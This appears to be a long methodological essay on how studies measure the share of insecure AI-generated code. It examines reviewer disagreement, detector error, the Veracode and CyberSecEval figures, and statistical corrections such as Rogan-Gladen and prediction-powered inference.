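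None of this code was AI-written, and reviewers may treat AI-written code differently. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 participants (37.5%) changed what they looked for when a label attributed the code to a language model. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and paid more attention to readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less expected more logical errors. Two reviewers might therefore also disagree about generated code because they trust AI to different degrees. Knowing the source could also bias a comparison between human and AI code, unless the researchers hide who wrote each program.

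### What adjudication does to the labels

Researchers usually want one label per program, so they need a way to settle disagreements. Discussion works well for oversights. If one reviewer points out that a password ends up in a log, the other can check the line and agree.

Discussion is less conclusive when the reviewers have made different assumptions. For the backup-script function described earlier, one reviewer may assume that only administrators can call it, and the other that anyone can. They can agree on a label, but only by choosing an assumption they can't verify from the code. Unless they record that assumption, a later reader will see an undisputed "insecure" label and won't know that it depended on who can call the function.

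The 50 RiskyPy programs show how much the choice of procedure can matter:

| Rule for the 17 disputed programs | Insecurity rate |
|---|---|
| Insecure only if both experts said so | 36% |
| Follow the first expert | 40% |
| Let the LLM judge decide | 48% |
| Follow the second expert | 66% |
| Insecure if either expert said so | 70% |

The 48% again comes from working backwards from the judge's published figures. Letting the judge decide the disputed programs would also raise its agreement with the final labels to 45 of the 50 programs, or 90%. Its verdicts would be the same, but they would become the labels for the disputed programs.

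A majority vote of three reviewers avoids this circularity but can hide how much they disagree. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues compared their LLM judge's verdicts on whether programs worked with the majority vote, and the two matched on 26 of 29 programs, with a kappa of 0.79. They left out a thirtieth program because one reviewer had skipped it and the other two were tied. But the most lenient and the strictest reviewers gave opposite verdicts on at least 20 of the 30 programs, so the third reviewer decided those. A different third reviewer might have produced quite different labels, and the judge might then have scored much worse.

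*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) used a more careful procedure to check 50 functions labeled vulnerable in each of several datasets. Reviewers read the code before and after the fix, the vulnerability's public record and, where available, the developers' discussion. A function counted as vulnerable if at least two of three reviewers said so, but if any reviewer was unsure, a security expert led a discussion. In the datasets that nobody had checked by hand, only 25% to 60% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct. Human review can therefore improve labels a great deal, at least when reviewers have this much context.

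In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, the faculty expert settled any disagreements that remained after discussion. But 972 of the 1,080 programs had only one reviewer, so no disagreement could arise and adjudication could not correct any errors there.

Running the code can settle some disputes but also create others. *VulValidate* (2026) compares results from running checks with labels that two other research teams assigned by hand. Both teams had labelled one function vulnerable, but an automated agent rejected the label after a memory-leak test, which had been shown to detect a known leak, found nothing. The study records the disagreement as unresolved, which preserves information that a forced verdict would have discarded.

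### Seeing a tool's report first

Reviewers who start from an analyser's report may label code differently from those who start from the code alone. The report most predictably affects what they examine. For example, Fu and colleagues checked only alerts, so their review could only lower the measured rate.

It is harder to say how much a report sways a reviewer's judgement about the code it flags. Fu and colleagues sometimes overruled Bandit, rejecting the CWE number for 55 of the 235 issues it reported. Bandit had labelled one type of alert, about starting a program without giving its full path, as command injection. The reviewers decided the problem was where the system looks for the program, which is a different CWE. But correcting an alert's category is easier than noticing that the alert is irrelevant.

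A report can also lead reviewers to stop searching too early. In their 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues planted an ordinary bug alongside the vulnerability. Eight of the explanations reviewers gave for missing the negative quantity were that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. They knew there was something to find and thought they had found it. An irrelevant alert could have the same effect.

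*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two ways of presenting a model's review to developers at the company WirelessCar. The developers generally preferred seeing the review upfront to asking for it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference doesn't show that seeing the review first helps people find more flaws.

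Giving reviewers the same detector report can raise their agreement without improving their accuracy. Suppose two reviewers receive `show_message` along with Bandit's warning about SQL injection. Both look at the query, see that `int()` blocks the attack and mark the program secure. They agree, but both have missed that the function never checks whether the visitor may read the message. If reviewers record a verdict before they open the report, researchers can measure the report's influence by seeing which verdicts change afterwards.

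## What widely quoted insecurity rates measure

The insecurity rates that news reports and vendors quote most often come from a handful of studies. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot completed were vulnerable. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), at Meta, introduced the benchmark *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, on which models wrote insecure code about 30% of the time. The popular figure of 45% comes from the *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) by Veracode, which sells a static analyser and has since repeated its test several times. A study funded by Checkmarx, another application security company, followed in July 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that only 24% to 36% of the answers in that study both worked and avoided the flaw their task targeted.

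| Study | Tasks | Detector | Unit counted | Must the code work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | 89 scenarios, each built around one CWE | CodeQL, or the researchers' own reading | Completions with the target CWE | No, but it must compile or parse |
| CyberSecEval | Prompts taken from code that Meta's rules had flagged | The same rules | Completions flagged | No |
| Veracode | 80 functions with a gap, 20 for each of four CWEs | Veracode's analyser | Completed functions with the target CWE | No, but it must compile |
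| Checkmarx-funded study | 200 tasks from two benchmarks | A check for the targeted flaw | Answers that work and lack the flaw | Yes |

### Copilot in 2021

Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot when it was new. They wrote 89 incomplete programs, most based on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one, which produced 1,689 usable programs. They checked each program only for the CWE that its scenario targeted, using CodeQL where a suitable query existed and checking by hand otherwise.

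The 40% figure is an average over three sets of scenarios. About 44% of programs were vulnerable in the main set, which covered 18 CWEs in C and Python. The rate was about 37% in a set of variations on a single SQL injection prompt, and about 28% in a set for Verilog, a language for designing hardware. Within the main set, the rate was about 50% for C and 38% for Python, so testing only one of these languages would have produced a different headline figure.

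Copilot was also sensitive to surrounding code. When the file already contained a database query, Copilot tended to follow its example, whether secure or insecure, and this had the strongest influence among the SQL variations.

### Meta's benchmark and its check on the detector

CyberSecEval detects insecure code with 189 static rules covering 50 CWEs in eight languages. Meta's team first ran the rules on open-source code and turned each match into a task. The tested model received either the lines just before the match or an instruction, written by a language model, that described the code. The team then ran the same rules on the tested models' answers.

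Every task therefore comes from a place where a programmer had already written code that the rules flag. This makes the rules good at detecting when a model repeats the programmer's mistake. But the 30% rate applies to places where insecure code was already likely, which are a small and unusual part of ordinary programming.

Meta's team hand-labelled 50 completions per language and found that the detector had 96% precision and 79% recall. If those figures hold for the whole benchmark, about 29% of completions were correctly flagged (0.30 × 0.96), and the true rate was about 36% (0.29 / 0.79). That recall is far above the 34% that Firouzi and Ghafari measured for CodeQL on generated Python, but it would probably be lower on other tasks, because Meta's tasks came from the detector's own findings. The labels also record only whether code follows an insecure practice, not whether anyone could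 exploit it.

### What Veracode's 80 tasks cover

Each of Veracode's tasks is a function with part of its body replaced by a comment. In the published example, the comment describes code that fetches the row of a `users` table matching a given ID. The model receives the function and an instruction to fill the gap, with no mention of security. Each combination of language (Java, JavaScript, C# or Python) and CWE has five tasks. The four CWEs are SQL injection (CWE-89); weak cryptographic algorithms (CWE-327); cross-site scripting, or XSS (CWE-80), where the browser runs untrusted text in a web page as code; and log injection (CWE-117), where untrusted text creates forged log entries.

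Veracode chose these CWEs partly because it considers its analyser very accurate on them, and for that reason it did not review the results by hand. It gives no recall or false positive rate in the report to support this. It says the analyser is not "path sensitive", meaning that it doesn't analyse each route through a program separately, so it may flag a value even when an earlier check has rejected every dangerous input.

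Picking weaknesses that suit the analyser should reduce errors, but it leaves out weaknesses that analysers handle badly, such as the missing permission check in `show_message`. Veracode also left out path manipulation, because a model can't determine which paths are legitimate in a given application.

Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), the press release that spread the 45% figure, describes the models' output as "functional code", but the study checked only that the code compiled, not that it worked. A function that never runs its query would pass. Veracode looked at a small subset by hand and found such cases extremely rare.

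The 45% is a failure rate on tasks chosen because they can be completed insecurely. People often repeat it as a share of all AI-written code, and Veracode has encouraged this reading. Its infographic *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) applies the later figure of 44% to the half of a codebase that AI now writes. Most functions don't build a query, encrypt anything, write a log entry or produce a web page. If one function in 20 did any of these, and models failed on 44% of those, about 2% of functions would contain one of these four flaws.

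### How the mix of weaknesses sets the total

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports an overall pass rate of 55%, but no type of task had a pass rate near that figure. The rates by weakness were 82% for SQL injection, 86% for cryptography, 15% for XSS and 13% for log injection.

The total is each CWE's pass rate multiplied by its share of the tasks, added up. Here is what the spring results would have given with other mixes:

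| SQL injection | Cryptography | XSS | Log injection | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 28% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | none | 61% |

Dropping the log injection tasks would raise the pass rate by 12 points, even with the same generated code. No mix of tasks is obviously right, because nobody designed the 80 tasks to match how often programmers ask for each kind of code.

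The first row uses the mix that Veracode describes, but its average is 49%, six points below the published total. The four language rates (62% for Python, 58% for C#, 57% for JavaScript and 29% for Java) average about 52%. In a balanced design, both averages should equal the total, apart from small differences caused by programs that don't compile.

The mix of tasks also affects rankings. A model that passed every SQL injection and cryptography task and failed all the others would score exactly 50%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that six of the 11 models tested in July 2026 scored between 50% and 53%, and this pattern may be why. To score 73%, a model must pass about 58 of the 80 tasks, including at least 18 of the 40 XSS and log injection tasks. Scores near the top of the table therefore depend heavily on how often a model cleans up text before using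 it.

Veracode suggests that Java scored low because models learned from old Java code written before SQL injection was well understood. But the same gap would appear if Veracode's analyser had more thorough rules for Java than for the other languages.

### Are the two low scores real flaws?

Veracode has given two explanations for the results on XSS and log injection. The 2025 report says that each task contains only one function, so the models "have no way of determining" which variables hold untrusted data. The spring 2026 update says that the models fail to follow data through an application. If the first explanation is right, the second can't account for these scores, because no model can trace a value through code it never received.

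An invented example shows the difficulty:

```python
def record_login(username):
    # log that this user has signed in
    logging.info("Signed in: %s", username)
```

If a username can contain a line break, a visitor could choose one that ends the log entry early and adds a fake one, which might mislead somebody investigating a break-in. The attack fails if the registration page rejects line breaks or the log format encodes them. The function is the same in every case, so an analyser that flags it has assumed that `username` is untrusted and that nothing elsewhere makes it safe.

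One could reasonably count the function as a failure anyway, because whoever writes it can't know who will call it later, and escaping the text takes little effort. But this argument is weaker than the one for parameterised queries, which, as the 2025 report points out, are safe whether or not the input is. Escaping text for a web page can go wrong if the caller has already escaped it. A visitor named O'Brien would then see `O&#39;Brien` on the screen.

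The 15% and 13% are therefore best read as the share of cases in which a model, without being told that the data was untrusted, produced code that the analyser accepted as sanitised. These rates are useful for describing a model's habits, but they don't show how much of the flagged code an attacker could exploit, because Veracode neither attacked the programs nor reviewed the findings. Adding a caller to each task would help. If half passed in a web request and half a fixed string, the test would show whether models sanitise when they need to and whether the analyser can distinguish the two cases.

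### The rise from 56% to 62%

Veracode reported an average pass rate of 56% in July 2026, with GPT-5.5 highest at 68%. On October 29, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for highest at 73%. The July rates below come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the October rates come from Vonk's (2026) blog post on the new results, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

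| Weakness | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| XSS | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Only XSS moved noticeably, but Vonk points out that a three-point rise in one of four equal categories adds less than one point to the total. Vonk also found that the 18 models' individual scores average 62%, while the four categories average only 50.4%.

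If the categories are weighted equally, these rates can't come from those 18 models. Even if the models had passed every SQL injection and cryptography task, pass rates of 18% and 12.6% in the other two categories would limit the overall rate to about 58%. The July figures have a similar problem. Veracode gives averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones, so the average across those same models can't be 56%.

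A likely explanation is that the headline figure covers only the newest models, while the breakdowns cover every model tested since the series began. Veracode had tested more than 150 by the spring. Suppose the July averages include 160 earlier models. The 18 new models would then have to pass about 45% of the XSS tasks to lift that average from 15% to 18%. By the same calculation, they would pass about 90% of the SQL injection tasks, 91% of the cryptography tasks and 18% of the log injection tasks. Their overall pass rate would be about 61%, close to the announced 62%.

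If this is right, XSS produced most of the gain, and the new models' improvement on XSS was much larger than the published three points. The estimate is rough, because rounding alone could shift the 45% by nearly ten points either way. Pooling also can't explain the gap in the first report, where the categories averaged 48% but the total was 55%, because there was only one round of testing.

It is also unclear how much else changed. The number of models rose from 11 to 18, so Veracode's choice of models may explain part of the increase. The July test used Veracode's usual 80 tasks, but Vonk notes that the October announcement doesn't give the number of tasks. Neither the 2025 report nor the spring update gives the analyser's version, and an update alone can change the rate, as newer CodeQL releases did in the study by Tang and colleagues. Veracode could settle the question by rescanning July's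 programs with October's analyser and reporting separately on models tested in both rounds.

Claims about the best model also need care. The October announcement calls 73% a record that beats a "previous high of 68%", but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points, so the new score is ahead of GPT-5 Mini's by less than one task. The July infographic overstates a change in the other direction when it says that the best "got worse", since the fall from 72% to 68% was about three tasks.

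A comparison within one family of models gives better evidence of progress. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% a year later. If the tasks and the analyser stayed the same, that difference of about 19 tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

### The Checkmarx-funded study

Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report carried out the study. Checkmarx funded it but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on two benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes. CyberSecEval uses short pieces of code, while in SusVibes a model has to make changes in real open-source projects where programmers once introduced a vulnerability.

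The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and lacked the targeted flaw. Lagonsin writes that roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers contained the flaw. Subtracting 24% and 36% from 100% gives a similar range, 64% to 76%, but that range also includes answers that didn't work. Among working answers alone, the insecure share could be anywhere from 57% to 75%, depending on which models had which scores.

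GPT-5.5 was tested in both Kabanov's study and Veracode's July test, and its results show how much a security rate depends on how it is measured. It passed 68% of Veracode's tasks, but at most 36% of its answers in Kabanov's study counted as both working and secure, a gap of at least 32 points. At most 17% of its answers in Kabanov's study failed to work, so the requirement that code must work explains at most 17 points of the gap. At least 15 points must come from other differences, such as the choice of tasks and how each study detected flaws.

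The prompt also affects the results. A reminder to follow good security practice improved results on the SusVibes tasks by only 1 to 8 points. Having the models first list ways the code might be attacked, known as a threat model, raised the share of working and secure answers to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. These steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Veracode's figures are for models without any such help.

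### Which figures can be compared

The insecurity rates were 40% in 2021, 30% in 2023, 45% in 2025 and, if answers that don't work count as failures, 64% to 76% in 2026. These figures don't establish a trend, because the tasks, the detectors, the models and the rule for code that doesn't work all changed between one figure and the next. The totals could have differed by this much even if every model had written equally secure code. Within a single Veracode test, the results for the four CWEs span more than 70 points.

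Comparisons between models in one round of one test are more reliable, because the tasks and the detector are the same for every model. These comparisons still depend on the detector making similar errors on each model's code, which is also an assumption in the formula for a reported rate.

Repeating a test over several years can show real change if the test stays the same. Kabanov's CyberSecEval results can be compared with Meta's 2023 results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only if both used the same prompts and the same version of Meta's rules. The prompts have also been public since then, so newer models may have seen them in training, and this problem grows with time. Lagonsin reports that models reproduced flaws that had been publicly documented before their training, so exposure to a known flaw doesn't guarantee a secure answer, though it could still help some models more than others.

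## Estimating and reporting a rate with imperfect detectors

The formula for a reported rate also works in reverse. If researchers know a detector's recall and false positive rate, they can estimate the true insecurity rate p from the reported rate q. Since q = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × p, it follows that

p = (q − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

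Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. Subtracting the false positive rate removes the flags that the detector would raise even if every program were secure. Dividing by recall minus the false positive rate, a difference known as Youden's J, then reverses the shrinkage caused by the detector's errors.

CodeQL flagged 20% of the programs that Firouzi and Ghafari labelled by hand. Its recall was 34% and its false positive rate was about 10.8%. The correction gives (20 − 10.8) / (34 − 10.8), or about 40%, compared with 39% in the human labels. This only checks the arithmetic, because the error rates came from the same programs. In practice, a researcher would take error rates from a labelled batch and use them to correct the rate for an unlabelled one.

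### Borrowed error rates

Correcting a flagged rate with error rates measured on another batch works only if the detector makes errors at the same rates in both batches. In Dai and colleagues' test on BigCodeBench, CodeQL flagged 1.2% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with SafeCoder wrote. Firouzi and Ghafari's error rates, a 34% true positive rate and a 10.8% false positive rate, give an impossible corrected rate of (1.2 − 10.8) / (34 − 10.8), or about −41%.

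A detector with those error rates would flag at least 10.8% of any large batch, so CodeQL must have behaved differently on BigCodeBench. Edwards and colleagues explain that an estimate below 0% or above 100% means that no true rate could have produced the reported rate with the chosen error rates.

A corrected estimate can fall between 0% and 100% and still be wrong. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites a test of GitHub Copilot on SecurityEval, a set of Python tasks, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Correcting 18.46% with Firouzi and Ghafari's error rates for CodeQL gives 33%, which looks plausible but is less than half the manual figure. The error rates didn't transfer even though some of Firouzi and Ghafari's tasks came from SecurityEval. The model and the reviewers were different.

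Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the mistake. In the terms used here, the corrected rate is off by

[p × (actual recall − borrowed recall) + (1 − p) × (actual false positive rate − borrowed false positive rate)] / borrowed J

If the true rate is 40%, the borrowed J is 0.25, and the detector's recall is 5 points lower than the borrowed figure, the estimate will be 8 points too low (0.40 × 0.05 / 0.25). The correction magnifies any mismatch more when the detector is weaker.

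Borrowing error rates can make a comparison between models worse than leaving it uncorrected. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Mistral Large wrongly put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 by 12.7 points. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 points.

### Small validation samples

Measuring error rates on the right kind of code solves this problem only if the sample is large enough. In Dai and colleagues' sample, for example, CodeQL detected 2 of the 21 insecure programs, which gives a 95% interval for recall of about 1% to 30%.

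Suppose CodeQL flags 1% of a large batch of similar programs and never raises a false alarm. The correction divides 1% by recall, which gives an estimated insecurity rate of about 10%, but the rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 85% depending on where in that interval the true recall lies. The assumption of no false alarms is also weakly supported. CodeQL flagged none of the 21 secure programs, but the interval for its false positive rate reaches 16%.

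Only insecure programs help to measure recall. If the true recall is about a third, 100 insecure programs are enough to estimate it to within about 9 percentage points. Finding 100 of them takes about 1,000 labels if one program in ten is insecure.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example. Of 225 pregnant participants in a survey, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction lowers this to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from below zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the estimated false positive rate, which is based on only 32 uninfected people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had a similar problem with an LLM judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. On one dataset, it had only three labelled items for estimating one of the judge's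 error rates, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The interval around a corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common methods treat these error rates as known, while Rogan and Gladen's own interval allows for the uncertainty but performs poorly. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) instead drew 200,000 plausible combinations of the error rates and the reported rate, and used the spread of corrected results as the interval. This method doesn't assume that a judge has perfect recall just because it missed nothing in a small sample. The interval for the corrected difference included zero, so the paper concluded that the correction couldn't support a headline claim.

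### Labelling a sample of the same programs

A sounder design avoids borrowing by labelling some of the programs whose insecurity rate the study wants to know:

1. Run the detector on every program.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged programs and another from the unflagged ones.
3. Have reviewers label both samples without seeing the detector's verdicts.
4. Multiply the insecure share in each sample by that group's share of all programs, and add the two results.

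Suppose a model writes 2,000 programs and an analyser flags 400 of them (20%). Reviewers label 60 flagged programs and find 42 insecure (70%). They also label 240 unflagged programs and find 72 insecure (30%). The estimated insecurity rate is 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 30%, or 38%.

The flagged sample contributes 0.20² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 60, or 0.00014, to the variance of the estimate, and the unflagged sample contributes 0.80² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 240, or 0.00056. Uncertainty about the share the analyser would flag in a new batch adds about 0.00001. The standard error is the square root of the total variance, about 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 33% to 43%.

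The weights matter whenever the sizes of the two samples are not proportional to the sizes of their groups. If reviewers had labelled 150 programs from each group and found the same percentages, half of the labelled programs would have been insecure, but the weighted estimate would still have been 38%. Sun and colleagues left out such weights when they calculated CodeQL's recall.

How the labels are divided also affects precision:

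| How to use 300 labels | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| 300 random programs, ignoring the analyser | ±5.5 points |
| 150 flagged and 150 unflagged | ±6.1 points |
| 60 flagged and 240 unflagged | ±5.2 points |

The equal split is less precise than ignoring the analyser because it assigns too few labels to the unflagged group, which holds most of the programs. Even the best split improves the margin only about as much as 30 extra labels would. The analyser in this example has a recall of 37% and a false positive rate of 10%, close to CodeQL's in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. A better detector helps much more. If it flagged a quarter of the programs, and 95% of flagged programs and 10% of unflagged ones were insecure, as in Sun and colleagues' sample, 300 well-divided labels would give a margin of about 3.6 points, compared with 5.2 if the detector were ignored.

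Showing reviewers the detector's verdict can invalidate these intervals. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* did this and acknowledges that it would pull labels towards the judge's verdict. Treating related programs as independent can also invalidate the intervals. Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 programs came from 108 tasks, and ten answers to one prompt often share a flaw, so a study like theirs should group programs by task when calculating uncertainty. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with eight equally good systems and ten tasks from each software repository, ignoring the grouping by repository produced a false difference 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a method that accounted for it.

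Researchers should also decide in advance how many labels to collect. If they keep labelling until the interval looks decisive, they are more likely to stop at a result produced by chance. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every case, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Ameur and colleagues offer a wider kind of interval that stays valid however often researchers check it.

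No sampling design removes mistakes in the labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human labels contain mistakes, a judge's estimated error rates measure its agreement with the human labeller, and that known human error rates can correct this only if the human and the judge err independently. The two experts who labelled RiskyPy programs found insecurity rates of 40% and 66%, and each expert's labels could have produced a narrow interval around a different rate.

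### Prediction-powered inference

The design above is a special case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines a few trusted labels with many machine predictions and makes no assumptions about how the predictions go wrong. For an insecurity rate, the estimate is

share flagged among all programs + (share insecure in the labelled sample − share flagged in the labelled sample)

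In the example with 60 flagged and 240 unflagged programs, 38% of the labelled sample is insecure and 20% is flagged. The analyser understates the rate by 18 points in the sample, and adding those 18 points to the overall flagged rate of 20% gives an estimate of 38%. The method never divides by J, so a weak detector can't magnify small errors.

A weak detector can still add noise. *PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions can make the original method less precise than using the labels alone. It adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the predictions count:

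share insecure in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

Here is what different weights would give for the example, if reviewers drew their 300 programs at random without regard to the analyser's verdicts:

| Method | λ | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.4 | ±5.2 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | ±5.8 points |
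| Rogan–Gladen | 3.7 | ±15 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction belongs in the same table because Fiedler shows that it amounts to setting λ to 1/J. Its advantage is that the labels can come from other programs, provided the error rates carry over. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for secure-or-insecure labels, PPI++ with the best weight is equivalent in large samples to weighting the flagged and unflagged groups separately.

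Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real judgements. People had compared answers from Claude Opus 4 with answers from three other models, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs. The researchers estimated Claude's win rate 1,000 times, each time treating a random 10% of the human votes as known. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the interval from the raw judge verdicts never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as intended and were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

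These judges were too weak to save much labour, though. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone have given an interval roughly 23 to 26 points wide. PPI++ also fell short in Fiedler's biology test. With Mistral Large as the judge, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval (5.9 to 23.7) that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

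Many studies of generated code already scan every program and label a few by hand, so using those labels to correct the headline rate would be a small additional step. The studies discussed so far use the labels only to describe the detector's accuracy and leave the rate uncorrected.

### Estimating errors without reference labels

The latent-class models that medical statisticians use could avoid labelling altogether, because they infer error rates from how often several detectors agree. If the detectors err independently among insecure programs and among secure ones, any agreement beyond chance must come from the programs' true status. For two detectors, the share of programs that both flag exceeds the share expected by chance by

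p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

where J₁ and J₂ are the two detectors' values of J. Two detectors provide only three facts: the share each one flags and the share both flag. There are five unknowns, namely the true rate and each detector's recall and false positive rate. A third detector raises both counts to seven, and the equations then have a solution, as long as every detector beats chance.

The method fails when detectors miss the same kind of flaw. The invented analyser described earlier flags 80% of programs with a recognisable flaw, 10% of programs with a missing check and 10% of secure programs. If three analysers behave this way and are otherwise independent, their verdicts on programs with missing checks follow the same pattern as their verdicts on secure programs, so the model puts both in the same class. It would estimate an insecurity rate of 10% for Model 1 and 20% for Model 2, when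 the true rates are 40% and 30%. It would also overestimate every analyser's recall, at 80%. The model fits these data perfectly, so neither a larger sample nor a test of fit would reveal the errors.

LLM judges are likely to break the independence assumption too. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share so much training material that their errors can depend on each other in any way. Without further assumptions, their verdicts give only a range for the true rate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that the pattern of judges' shared errors limits how informative their consensus can be. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of a three-judge model rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' errors became more dependent. Adding human labels for a random 10% of cases kept the average error at or below 1 point.

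Some researchers use repeated verdicts from one model in place of several detectors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this with a latent-class model that requires J to be above zero but allows either error rate to exceed 50%. One small language model it tested wrongly accepted 79% of bad items. A majority vote over many runs would accept most bad items, whereas the latent-class model can in principle correct for the bias. But if a judge never notices missing permission checks, repeated runs won't reveal them. Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample by default, with a panel of judges as an additional check.

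### What a study should report

Readers can't correct or compare a rate without knowing how the study produced it. The entries below show what an imaginary study of two models might state:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of "insecure" | The program contains the CWE its task targets, and any function argument may come from an attacker |
| Models and dates | Exact model versions, prompts, settings and the week of the test |
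| Detectors | Each tool's version, rule snapshot and minimum severity; each LLM judge's version and full prompt |
| Programs counted | 2,000 per model, with separate totals for programs that don't work or that a detector couldn't process |
| Combination rule | Insecure if either analyser flags it, with each analyser's rate also shown alone |
| Breakdown | The rate for each CWE, with the number of tasks behind it |
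| Error rates | Recall and false positive rate for each model, with intervals and the number of labels |
| Ranking | Model 1 is safer according to the analysers and human labels, but not the LLM judge |

Lunghi and colleagues follow several of these practices. They froze Semgrep's rules, stated the severity thresholds for both analysers, and published their programs and human labels. They also ran the models they accessed over the internet three times, because the outputs varied even with the setting meant to remove randomness.

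Fiedler's checklist for LLM judges adds that researchers should report whether they corrected their rates, whether they measured the judge's errors separately for each model, and the difference in J between models, with an interval. If that difference is large, or J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

A ranking of models needs its own statement of uncertainty. If two models each have a margin of 5.2 points, as in the worked example, the margin for the difference between them is about 7.4 points, so a 5-point lead would not be enough to tell which is safer. Ameur and colleagues suggest giving each model a range of possible ranks, such as "second to fourth", and placing one model above another only when the data support it.

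### The case for one cheap, fixed tool

Labelling programs by hand is slow. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per program, labelling 300 programs takes 50 hours. Comparing ten models, with two reviewers each labelling 300 programs per model, takes 1,000 hours. An analyser can scan the same programs with little human effort, and anyone can repeat the scan. Sun and colleagues defend their use of CodeQL on these grounds. They describe its score as a proxy for security and base their conclusions on relative trends between methods.

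This is reasonable for many purposes. A company that wants to know whether a new model version writes more SQL injection flaws can run the same rules on the same tasks each month and investigate any jump. Researchers can also use a fixed tool to screen dozens of ideas before testing a few properly.

Relative trends are reliable only if the detector's error rates stay about the same, which is less likely when a method changes which flaws remain. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, for example, the LLM judge confirmed only two of the 12 gains that the analysers reported.

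A study can run the automated detector on all its programs and collect labels only where a conclusion depends on them, such as for the two leading models or the versions before and after a security fix. Researchers can also reuse the labels when a new analyser or judge appears, running it on the same programs to measure its errors without another review. A new code-generating model, however, writes new programs, and some of those will need labels.
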